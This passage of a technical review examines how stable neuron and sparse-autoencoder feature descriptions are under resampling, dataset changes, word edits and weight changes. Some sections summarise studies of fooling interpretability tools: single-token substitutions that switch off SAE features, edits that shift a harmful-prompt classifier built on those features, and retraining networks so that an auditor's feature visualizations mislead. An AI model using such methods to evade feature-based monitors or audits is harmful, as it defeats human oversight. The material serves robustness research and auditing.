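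*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a related result for random samples of clean images. For common similarity measures, the probability p of returning the wrong concept satisfies

p ≤ |C| · exp(−Δ²n / 4Q²)

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts, Δ is the margin between the right concept and all others, n is the number of images and Q is a constant that depends on the similarity measure. A unit with half the margin needs four times as many images for the same guarantee. The formula concerns sampling and not added noise, but the role of the margin is the same in both.

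The noise tests on Network Dissection counted all 512 channels, apparently including ones that no concept fits well. Bau and colleagues would not have called a unit a detector if its IoU was below 0.04. Some of the 31 units whose descriptions changed at a noise level of 0.02 may be such poorly fitted units, and a change matters little if the original description was poor. Reporting the change rate separately for units above and below 0.04 would have settled this, and so would plotting changes against the margin. Both require only numbers that Network Dissection already computes.

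### Newer description methods

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments on a newer description method, or a defence tested on one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) lists several such methods besides CLIP-Dissect. One is Describe-and-Dissect, which gives a unit's most activating inputs to pretrained language models and so depends on the supplied images much as MILAN does. Another is MAIA, an AI agent that can also generate new images or edit existing ones to test hypotheses about a unit. It might be harder to fool because it isn't limited to the company's images, but this is untested.

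Papers that introduce new methods mostly evaluate things other than robustness to altered images. The experiments in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) address three questions: whether contrasting examples improve the candidate descriptions, whether they improve the final choice, and whether the approach carries over to specialised fields such as images of skin lesions. Robustness isn't among them, although it would matter in a medical setting.

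The closest thing to a defence comes from *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), which studied an attack that hides what a unit does by altering the network instead of the images. The attack could change which images activated the unit most, but looking at a wider range of highly activating images often revealed the original concept. Using more than 15 images might give MILAN some protection in the same way. This would probably help less against altered probing images, because someone who has altered nearly every picture of a bus has left few clean ones to find.

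## Resampling or replacing the probing data

A unit's description can change even when nobody has tampered with the images. If Broden had contained other photographs from the same sources, Network Dissection would have computed slightly different IoUs and might have returned different concepts for some units.

The fullest study of this effect is *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, a workshop paper that Ge Yan, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng presented in December 2025. They treat neuron description as the inverse of machine learning, which lets them borrow a standard method from learning theory. The method bounds how much worse a network may do on new examples than on its training examples, and they use it to bound how much worse a concept may fit a unit in general than on the probing dataset.

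### How far a measured score can be from the true one

The simplest similarity measure is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree (the unit is active and the concept is present, or neither). Let s(c) be the true accuracy of concept c over the whole population of images, and ŝ(c) the accuracy on n images drawn from it. Each image contributes a 0 or a 1, so ŝ(c) is an average of n independent values. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

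P(|ŝ(c) − s(c)| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−2nr²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small probability δ and solving for r gives the convergence rate:

r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.014. This value holds for a single concept chosen in advance. A description method instead picks the concept with the highest measured score from a set C, and that score is more likely than the others to be too high by chance.

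A union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of the |C| scores is off by more than r cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. If each concept may fail with probability δ/|C| only, the sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for every concept is at most

r(δ/|C|) = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this is √(10.6 / 20,000), or about 0.023. The error is only 70% larger than with one concept, because |C| is inside a logarithm. Using the 20,000 English words that CLIP-Dissect normally uses would raise it only to 0.026.

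The chosen concept's true score is therefore at most 2r (here 0.046) below the best concept's, because its measured score is at least as high and each measured score can be off by at most r. This limits the loss in similarity but not the chance of getting a different word, since two concepts with true scores 0.01 apart can still swap ranks from one sample to the next.

The derivation assumes a finite concept set, a similarity measure between 0 and 1, and images drawn independently from the population of interest. Network Dissection counts pixels, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so n should be closer to the number of photographs than to the number of pixels. The group found no simple formula for measures of the kind CLIP-Dissect uses, but when they simulated several of these measures, the errors still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

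### Why rare concepts need more data

For AUROC, which here compares the unit's activations on images with and without the concept, the convergence rate also depends on ρ, the share of images that show the concept:

r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n)

If the concept appears in one image per thousand, the same 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images give an error of about 0.73. A unit with a measured AUROC of 1 could then have a true AUROC of 0.27, which is worse than guessing, so the bound is almost uninformative.

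The error is this high because only ten of the 10,000 images contain the concept. AUROC compares these ten with the rest, so adding more images without the concept cannot make up for having so few with it. Reducing the error to 0.023 would require about ten million images.

Yan and colleagues derive the rates for precision, recall and IoU by treating each measure as accuracy on the images in its denominator. The table gives the results of their formulas for two cases that they also simulated, again with 10,000 images and 1,000 candidates. In both cases, the unit is active on 5% of images. The concept is common in one case, appearing in 5% of images, and rare in the other, appearing in 0.1%.

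| Measure | Images that count | Error, common concept | Error, rare concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | Those that activate the unit | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IoU | Those that activate the unit or show the concept | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Recall | Those that show the concept | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | Limited by the smaller of the groups with and without the concept | 0.11 | 0.73 |

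The simulations, run on 1,000 random datasets, showed the same broad pattern. Accuracy had the smallest errors in both cases, and for the rare concept AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. But the bounds are worst-case, and typical errors are smaller. For example, the unit is active on 90% of the images that show the rare concept, and an estimate of that share from ten such images has a standard deviation of just under 0.1.

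The paper suggests that practitioners could use these rates to choose a measure, switching away from AUROC when concepts are rare. However, a score can converge quickly and still be useless. The unit in the simulations is inactive on 95% of images, so a concept that never appears has an accuracy of 0.95. The common concept overlaps well with the unit's activity, with an IoU of 0.43, and has an accuracy of 0.96. A good description therefore scores only 0.01 higher than an empty one, much less than the 0.046 that the bound allows.

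IoU separates these two concepts easily but needs more data than is available for many units. In the scene classifier that Mu and Andreas studied, the best single concept had an average IoU of 0.059, so its average lead over the runner-up was at most 0.059. Even with a lead that large, the formula requires about 6,100 images that activate the unit or show the concept.

More data seems to help in practice. Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on the same ResNet-50 units with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. The four runs labeled one unit "merchandising" once, "slogan" once and "signage" twice, and another "python" twice, "reptiles" once and "sculpture" once. The researchers judged that the descriptions became more accurate with more images, though they show only a few examples.

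### Counting votes over resampled datasets

To use the bound for a particular unit, one has to know the margin between the right concept and the others. Yan and colleagues therefore also measure stability directly with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that uses the dataset at hand as a stand-in for the population. The procedure works with any description method:

1. Draw n images at random from the n images of the probing dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. The new dataset has the same size but contains some images several times and leaves out about 37% of them.
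2. Run the description method on the new dataset and record the concept.
3. Repeat this K times and count the votes for each concept.
4. Starting with the most frequent concept, add concepts to a set until together they have at least t votes.

Suppose 100 resamples give 70 votes for "bus", 20 for "truck", 6 for "van" and 4 for "road". With t = 95, the set is "bus", "truck" and "van". A reader learns more from this set than from the single word "bus", which would be the same with 40 votes or 100.

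The group applied the procedure to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with K = 100 and t = 95. Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect and returned more concrete concepts. CLIP-Dissect gave words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", but also "Birding" for a unit where Network Dissection missed it. The paper suggests that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses where the concept appears in the image. The difference could also come from a longer list of candidates for CLIP-Dissect, which would contain more near-synonyms to switch between. Words such as "fostering" point to a longer list, because Broden is unlikely to label them. In further examples, the group gave both methods Broden's images and concepts.

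They also report averages for three networks, but not the number of units. The last column of the table follows from the vote shares. If a unit's most frequent concept receives a share q of the votes, two resamples agree with probability between q² and q.

| Network | Method | Votes for the top concept | Concepts needed to cover 90% of runs | Units on which two resamples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
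| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 | 21–37% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 | 33–55% |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 | 9–17% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 | 49–74% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 | 72–92% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 | 46–71% |

Network Dissection has both the best and the worst result here. The worst is on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, where its most frequent concept gets just over a quarter of the votes. So it is the more stable method on two of the three networks, and the paper doesn't explain the exception.

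### Testing the coverage guarantee

The paper attaches a guarantee to the set from step 4, namely a lower bound on the probability that it contains the right concept. One condition is that the right concept is among the candidates. Another is a margin Δ between it and every other concept. For accuracy, the previous section's limit on the probability p of returning a wrong concept becomes

p ≤ 2|C| exp(−nΔ²/2)

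The guarantee depends sharply on the margin. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, a margin of 0.05 gives p below 0.01, while a margin of 0.03 gives a value above 1, which is no guarantee. A list of 20,000 English words contains both "sofa" and "couch", so the margin for a sofa unit is probably close to zero. The theorem also defines the "right" concept as the one with the highest similarity, so if no candidate fits the unit, the guarantee covers the least bad one.

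The formula for the guarantee appears in two versions that contradict each other. Let k be the number of votes that the set received. In the main text, the bound is

Σ (K choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to K − k − 1

With 100 runs and k = 95, this is the probability that at most four independent runs go wrong. The proof in the appendix ends with the same sum but swaps p and 1 − p. If each run goes wrong with probability p = 0.01, the main text's formula gives 99.7% and the appendix's gives practically zero. For p = 0.99, the appendix's formula gives 99.7%, which would mean that a method that is wrong 99 times out of 100 has near-certain coverage. The appendix formula is wrong because an earlier step of the proof uses the wrong tail of the binomial distribution.

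A direct count gives a better bound than either. If the right concept is missing from a set with 95 of the 100 votes, it received at most five votes. This almost never happens when the runs are independent and each is right at least 95% of the time. Under those conditions, the formula in the main text is valid but needlessly weak, since it guarantees only 44% coverage.

The resamples are not independent samples from the population, and this problem is more serious than the algebra. The error probability p refers to a fresh sample from the population, but all 100 resamples come from one parent dataset. If that dataset contains unusual bus photographs that favour "truck", most of the resamples will favour "truck" too. Going from 100 to 10,000 resamples would make the binomial sum look much better without adding any new images. The vote counts are still a useful measure of how much a description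 depends on individual images, but the stated coverage probability doesn't follow from them.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use votes over subsamples to derive a more modest guarantee. They study circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task or represent a concept. Their method repeatedly deletes images at random, reruns the search for the circuit and keeps a component only if it wins a large share of the votes. If each run deletes 90% of the images on average and a component needs more than 95% of the votes, their formula guarantees that any five additions, removals or replacements of images would not change the decision. The method estimates vote shares from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. A certified component can still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether changes to the dataset would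 alter the decision. It also covers far fewer changes than the 2,532 images that Srivastava and colleagues altered to disguise their bus unit.

### Resampling as a baseline

Resampling gives a baseline for judging the noise results. On ResNet-50, two resamples of clean images give different Network Dissection concepts for at least 21% of units, while Gaussian noise of 0.02 changed 6% of descriptions in a layer of VGG16. The networks differ, so this only hints that faint noise matters less than which images are sampled. The noise did cause those changes, since Network Dissection is deterministic, but someone who relies on the descriptions should probably worry first about which images are in the dataset. The designed perturbation changed 96% of descriptions, well above the resampling baseline.

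The baseline also takes little compute, because the network processes each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, Yan and colleagues found that 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time with Broden's 1,198 concepts. With 20,000 words, the resamples took 349 seconds and the rest of the procedure took 278. A method like MILAN would take more compute, because a second network has to generate a new phrase for every resample.

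*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, which introduced the INVERT method, instead reports a measure of statistical significance for each description. Significance is a weaker property than stability, because "bus" and "truck" can both match a unit far better than chance, and the method may still switch between them when the probing data change.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, starts from a concept and looks for the neurons that respond to it. The study tests 188 Python constructs, such as the for loop, in a code model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each construct, Wilam generates two sets of prompts from the same written distribution and computes a profile from each, with one number per neuron. The distance between the two profiles is the resampling noise, which serves as the unit of measurement. Changing the proportions of the surrounding details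 in the prompts moved the profile by a median of 2.34 units, and by less than one unit for only four constructs.

Wilam also found that this unit is too small. Both sets use the same eight basic versions of each construct and differ only in details such as names and surrounding code, so the distance between them doesn't include the effect of choosing other basic versions. Bootstrap resamples similarly share their parent dataset. A stricter test would use samples with no images in common. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a paper on selecting variables in scientific data, describes Shah and Samworth's scheme, which repeatedly draws pairs of subsamples that don't overlap. For neuron descriptions, a researcher could split the probing dataset into random halves and compare the results. Each half has fewer images than the full dataset, so this would somewhat overstate the instability, which is safer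 than understating it.

### Replacing the dataset

Resampling shows what happens with other images from the same source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already noticed the effect of changing the source when studying a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and recorded the last layer's 768 activations for each sentence. They read the ten sentences in each corpus that most activated a given unit.

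The top sentences for unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs when they were drawn from Quora questions. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects such as a document or business card out of a bag or pocket. Someone who saw only one corpus would have been confident of a description that the other two contradict.

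To see how general this was, six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for units (80%) and in 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences (14%). Across the four corpora, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators also found a pattern in 27 of 33 sets (82%) for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all the units. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper reports no confidence intervals. Wilson's formula gives 61–91% for units, 66–91% for random directions and 6–31% for random sentences. The samples are therefore large enough to show that top sentences share patterns, but they show no sign that units are more meaningful than arbitrary directions.

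Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. Second, sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things, so any ten neighbours seem to share a pattern. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others, with rates from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

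Two of their other measurements suggest that a unit's top examples reflect the corpus more than the unit. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. The illusion persisted when they removed such outliers. In 62% of comparisons between corpora, all of the top ten sentences from one corpus activated the unit more than any of the top ten from the other, so the weaker corpus's sentences would not have made the top ten in a combined dataset.

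Some units track the same words in all four corpora, but most relationships between a word and a unit that appear in one corpus don't carry over to all the others. The group checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily as a unit's activation increases. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of pairs of a word and a unit. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single corpus and for 1.9% in all four at once, which is far more than chance would produce in four independent tests.

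In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in images. They used Network Dissection to describe the units of a scene classifier twice, first with 19,733 images from ADE20k and then with 10,103 from Pascal, two of the datasets that make up Broden. They compared the 123 units with an IoU above 0.04 on both. Unit 386 was "autobus" with one dataset and "bus" with the other, which is only a difference in labelling. But unit 239 changed from "pool table" to "horse", and unit 257 from "tent" to "bus".

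The main text counts 60 units with very different descriptions and the appendix counts 69, so the share is either 49% or 56%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It may come from judgments about borderline pairs such as "runway" and "airplane", which the researchers counted as similar. Either share is striking because these units all passed the usual threshold for a good match in both datasets.

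The same paper tested the concept vectors that TCAV uses, which are directions in a layer's activations that separate images with a concept from images without it. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet each vector recognised its concept well. In a layer with hundreds of units, many different directions can recognise the same concept, so two vectors from the same dataset might also differ a good deal. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no comparison within a single dataset for either method, though ADE20k would have made one easy because half of it is almost exactly the size of Pascal.

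They advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the classifier's last layer on the probing images to imitate its original predictions. A more accurate imitation indicates a closer resemblance. The retrained classifier matched the original predictions for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. This favours ADE20k, but an auditor who wants to know what a unit does on unusual inputs may need kinds of images that the training data lacked.

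### Sampling error or several meanings

A change from "pool table" to "horse" could mean that one description was an accident of sampling, or that the unit responds to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 for both concepts, and concluded that units with several meanings don't explain the result.

The check is weaker than it looks, because IoU depends on how common a concept is. Network Dissection marks only 0.5% of pixels, so if pool tables cover less than 0.02% of a dataset's pixels, the IoU for "pool table" stays below 0.04 even if the unit marks every pool table pixel. Concept frequencies differ greatly between the two datasets. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. So some of the other 62 units may well respond strongly to both of their concepts.

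A larger dataset reduces sampling error but doesn't remove a neuron's second meaning, so a researcher can tell the two apart by drawing two non-overlapping samples from each source and testing each description on images from the other source.

| Two samples from one source | Each description, tested on the other source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give different descriptions | Not yet informative | Too few images, or several concepts with nearly equal scores |
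| Agree | Still predicts the unit's activations | The unit responds to both concepts, or to a broader one that includes them |
| Agree | No longer predicts them | The description names something that only accompanies the real cause in one source |

The cross-test should use AUROC, which doesn't change merely because a concept is common or rare. Researchers can remove its weakness with rare concepts by deliberately collecting images of the concept. With 500 images that show a concept, 500 that don't, and only two descriptions to test, the error bound is 0.09, compared with 0.73 for the rare concept among 1,000 candidates with 10,000 random images.

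When different datasets produce different descriptions, the feature may represent a broader concept that covers both. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports an SAE feature that seems to represent computer viruses when probed with a corpus of code and biological viruses when probed with other text, with similar scores for both descriptions. "Viruses" may be the best description, and neither kind of text alone would have suggested it.

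## Changing one word of the input, or the network's weights

The tests so far reran the description method on altered images or other data, but most people who use descriptions never rerun the method. When a feature activates on a new text, they look up its stored description and assume it describes that text. This works only if the feature responds as described to texts the method never processed, and if the description still fits after someone retrains the network. Researchers have tested the first condition by changing single words of an input, and the second by changing the network's weights.

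A surprising result in such a test can mean three different things.

| What the tester observes | What has failed |
|---|---|
| The unit responds to ordinary inputs as before, but its description or picture changes | The description method |
| A harmless edit switches the unit on or off | The unit, whose response is fragile |
| The unit is inactive on ordinary new inputs that fit the description | The description, which is false outside the inputs it was written from |

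### Replacing a word with a synonym

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much one-word edits to a text change which SAE features are active in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, two families of open language models. They added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text and read the features at the last word, where the model is about to name the topic.

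Their main measure is the concept overlap ratio. It takes the k most active features for each of two texts and computes

overlap = |I₁ ∩ I₂| / k

where I₁ and I₂ are the two sets of features. If k is 60 and 42 features are in both sets, the ratio is 0.7. The paper sets k to the number of features that are active on an unrelated comparison text.

For the ordinary test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original was 71% and 73% for two SAEs on the smaller Gemma model, 69% and 72% for two on the larger one, and 66% on Llama 3. Yet none of the individually tracked features switched on or off.

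An overlap of 66% is a larger change than it seems, because unrelated texts also share features. The group used pairs of unrelated texts that overlapped by less than 30% (35% for the smaller Gemma model). On Llama 3, replacing one word with a synonym therefore lowers the overlap almost half as much as replacing the whole text with an unrelated one. The paper doesn't report the overlap after replacing a word with a random one, which would show whether synonyms affect the features differently from other words.

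The individual features stayed stable partly because of how the group chose them. For each text, they tracked a few features with the highest activations and a few with the lowest. The stability of the lowest ones is uninformative because many are probably dead, meaning no input activates them. But the strongest features also stayed stable when a synonym replaced a word, so the changes must be among the weaker ones.

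Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the same pattern with paraphrases. They trained SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input, so a feature can drop out because others overtake it. In one layer of GPT-2, the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. One feature fell from 128th place, the last that counted, to 155th, although the paraphrase preserved the sentence's content. The overlap ratio also has a cutoff at place k, so it counts many small changes in rank as lost features.

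Huang and colleagues also found that rare features are more fragile than common ones. Features active on 0.5–5% of inputs stayed active on 58% of paraphrases in one collection and 47% in a larger one. In the first collection, features active on at least half of inputs stayed active 96% of the time. But a feature active on half of all inputs should also be active on about half of unrelated texts, while a rare one should be active on 5% at most. Compared with that 5%, 47% is good evidence that rare features respond to something that paraphrases usually preserve. Some of the losses may be correct, because a feature that responds to a particular wording should switch off when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the network has lost a concept when a feature switches off.

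Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested other harmless edits on 27 SAEs and 1,000 prompts, reading the features at the end of a phrase that stayed the same. Of the originally active features, 81% stayed active when they added punctuation, but only 53% did when they put an irrelevant sentence before the prompt. This larger change isn't necessarily a fault in the features, since the model had more text to represent. When Mei and Ma blocked the model's access to the added sentence in Pythia, a family of small language models, the changes in the most affected features shrank to 5.5% of their original size, so nearly all of the change in those features came from the model's use of that sentence.

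### The worst single word

Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for the replacement token that changes the features most. The table shows results for generated sentences about art and science, taken from the first version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Each number is an average over all positions in the text, so the result at the most damaging position would be more extreme.

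| After replacing one token | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original text | 15% | 20% |
| Gain in overlap with a chosen unrelated text | 29 points | 32 points |
| Strongest features of the original that switched off | 34% | 33% |
| Features active only on the unrelated text that switched on | 59% | 61% |
| Features active only on the original that switched off | 86% | 85% |

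As with images, designed changes have a much larger effect than ordinary ones. Word changes found by search switched off a third of the strongest features, while synonyms switched off none.

The 15–20% overlap between the altered and original text is also lower than the roughly 31% overlap between unrelated sentences in this dataset. This is probably because many of the replacement tokens don't belong in ordinary prose. In one business headline, "Office Depot" became "Office UITableView", where "UITableView" is a term from app programming. The model may represent the altered text as partly code or as garbled, in which case features for code or garbled text should activate.

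This matters because the paper's definition of robustness assumes that a small edit is a small change in meaning. Formally, there are constants L₁ and L₂ such that for any texts x and x′

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ m(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, and m is the difference in meaning. As stated, this says very little. A model accepts texts of limited length, so there are finitely many, and some L₂ will always be large enough. The assumption is useful only if L₂ is small, and everyday examples suggest that it isn't. Inserting "not" is one edit and reverses a sentence. Perfect synonyms break the other half of the assumption, because they change the text without changing the meaning at all.

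The synonym test mostly avoids this problem, so it is better evidence about everyday use than the worst-case numbers are. The worst-case numbers matter when using SAE features to monitor a model, because an adversary doesn't need to write natural sentences.

### Did the model change, or only its features?

If changing a word alters how the model represents the text's meaning, the features should change too. Li and colleagues checked for such changes with linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly, without the SAE. Each probe detected one broad property of a text, such as whether a headline was about business or a film review was positive, and was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the false negative rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by 2.3 or less in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

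The first version of the paper used a different control. The model completed a sentence about the text's topic, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the answer had changed notably. In 95–100% of cases, replacing a single token did not notably change the answer.

Both controls show that the model still represents the general topic. Li and colleagues also conclude that the edits do not substantially alter the model's internal representations, but the probes can't establish this. An SAE's only input is the model's activations, so its features cannot change unless the activations do. A probe measures the activations along a single direction, and a headline can remain recognisable as business news after the company's name has disappeared. The changes in the features may reflect a real loss of detail that the probe was not trained to detect.

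It would also help to measure how far the edit moves the model's activations, compared with how far a random word moves them, and to run a probe on the SAE features instead of the activations. If that probe still found the topic too, the changes in individual features would have removed little information.

Mei and Ma made a measurement close to the second one. They trained linear classifiers on SAE features to separate harmful from benign prompts, froze the classifiers, and edited the prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, the features that changed most consistently under these edits each shifted the classifier's score by 0.240 on average, compared with 0.022 for other features with similar classifier weights. The changes therefore affect a monitor that relies on the features.

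### When the description is false

Li and colleagues consider written descriptions only for a few features from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of SAE features. Their overlap ratio and probes don't involve the descriptions. One feature in Gemma 2 9B activates on verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio, replacing the word "several" with "Mesozoic" stopped the feature from activating on "hurled".

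This text still contained the word that the description names, so the description is false if it is read as a claim about all texts. That seems harsh, because people rarely write about Mesozoic stabbings, and a feature that fails only on texts found by a search is better called fragile. The description should be called false when the feature is also inactive on ordinary new texts that fit the description.

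*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this more directly. A language model receives 15 texts that activate a feature and writes new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Some features look interpretable on their top texts but have low sensitivity, so a description written from those texts would also fit many texts that don't activate the feature. In preliminary experiments, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the language model was also given the feature's automatic description. This is evidence against the descriptions, although the model may have followed a short phrase too loosely.

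The test can't fully distinguish a false description from a poor imitation. If a feature responds to a detail that neither the description nor the writing model captured, the new texts will lack that detail. The description is then at fault, and the feature itself may be reliable.

### Changing the network but not its outputs

A company under audit controls the network as well as the images. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tested whether the pictures people use to interpret a unit in an image classifier can change while the network's outputs stay nearly the same. These pictures are either the natural images that activate the unit most, which MILAN uses to write its phrases, or synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

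Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, retrained a network so that different natural images activated its units most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added components to a network that affect only the synthetic images. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* also changed the synthetic images, but by retraining alone, which leaves no suspicious components for an auditor to find.

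| | Nanfack and colleagues | Geirhos and colleagues | *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet | Inception-V1 | ResNet-50 |
| Units altered | One whole layer | One whole layer | One unit |
| Accuracy before and after | 56.5%, 56.2% | 69.1%, 68.7% | 76.1%, 75.1% |
| Top natural images | Mostly replaced | Almost unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
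| Synthetic images | Mostly unchanged | Replaced | Replaced |

The interpretation method failed in the last two columns. The altered ResNet-50 unit still separated wolf spiders from other images with an AUROC of 1.00, but its synthetic image now resembled a Dalmatian.

The AlexNet result is different because the units themselves changed. Nanfack and colleagues ranked a large set of images by how strongly they activated each unit, before and after retraining. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.53, which means that about 76% of image pairs kept their order. The new top images correctly show what now activates the units most, but a network with the same outputs doesn't necessarily have the same units inside.

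As a baseline, the group retrained the network without trying to change the top images, and the correlation was 0.969. This baseline is weak because little in the retraining would change the weights. It only rewarded the network for reproducing its original outputs, which the network already did at the start. Retraining on new data, or making random weight changes of the same size, would better show how much units vary in ordinary use. The group also checked whether the old behaviour had moved to another unit in the layer, and found little sign of it.

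One of their experiments closely resembles the audit of skin-colour units. They used MILAN to find units related to people and retrained the network so that the top images for these units looked more balanced by gender. The network's decisions stayed about as biased as before. The gap between genders in the share of baseball players it recognised fell from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

These studies are proofs of concept on older classifiers, though the revised *Gradient Slingshots* paper also includes a vision transformer and a CLIP model. It proposes a simple check, comparing the synthetic image with the top natural images. For the wolf spider unit, 72 of the top 100 natural images were the same before and after the change, but the most activating image had become a Dalmatian, so an auditor who looked only at that image would have been fooled. The check would also expose the altered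 AlexNet, whose top natural images changed while its synthetic images stayed the same. It might miss a change aimed at both kinds of image, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that even using both kinds together may not be reliable.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in unaltered networks. For each class, they compared the activations that a synthetic image causes throughout Inception-V1 with those that natural images of the class cause. A score of 1 means the activations are as similar as those of two natural images of the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as those of images from different classes. Synthetic images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat image are no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph are, even though the synthetic image strongly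 activates the cat unit at the end. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses about a unit, and other evidence to confirm those hypotheses.

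## Changing the corpus, the examples and the explaining model

Researchers usually judge how well a description fits an SAE feature by its score, and they compare average scores to argue that one kind of SAE is more interpretable than another. But a score also depends on the test texts, the model that wrote the description and the model that judges it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues at ETH Zürich varied four such choices one at a time and compared their effects with the effect of using a different kind of SAE.

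The experiments used one layer from each of two language models: Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model 50 times larger. Each test on a single SAE covered about 160 to 270 features.

| Choice | What the group compared |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile (the mixed text on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia and computer code |
| Draw | Five random sets of ten texts, each from the 100 that activate the feature most |
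| Explainer | Descriptions by Gemini Flash and by GPT-4o-mini |
| Paraphrase | The original description and three rewordings |
| Architecture | Three kinds of SAE |

Changing the corpus or drawing new examples changed the texts the explainer saw, so both the description and the test could change. In the paraphrase test, the texts stayed the same.

Gemini Flash scored the descriptions throughout, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, a metric from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most are the ones that show the described concept. A language model rates each text as showing the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the partial cases are dropped. The remaining texts are ranked by activation, and purity is the average precision of this ranking. Suppose the first and third of four ranked texts show the concept.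 The share of texts showing it is 1/1 through the first text and 2/3 through the third, so purity is the average of the two, 0.83. One feature that Puri and colleagues examined responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its purity.

### Measuring agreement

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

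ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

Here σ²(between) is the variance of the features' true scores, and σ²(within) is the variance of one feature's score when a choice changes. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) rates values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. It adds that a low value may simply mean that the subjects (here, the features) hardly differ.

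Suppose four features get these scores in two draws:

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 2 with every score 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
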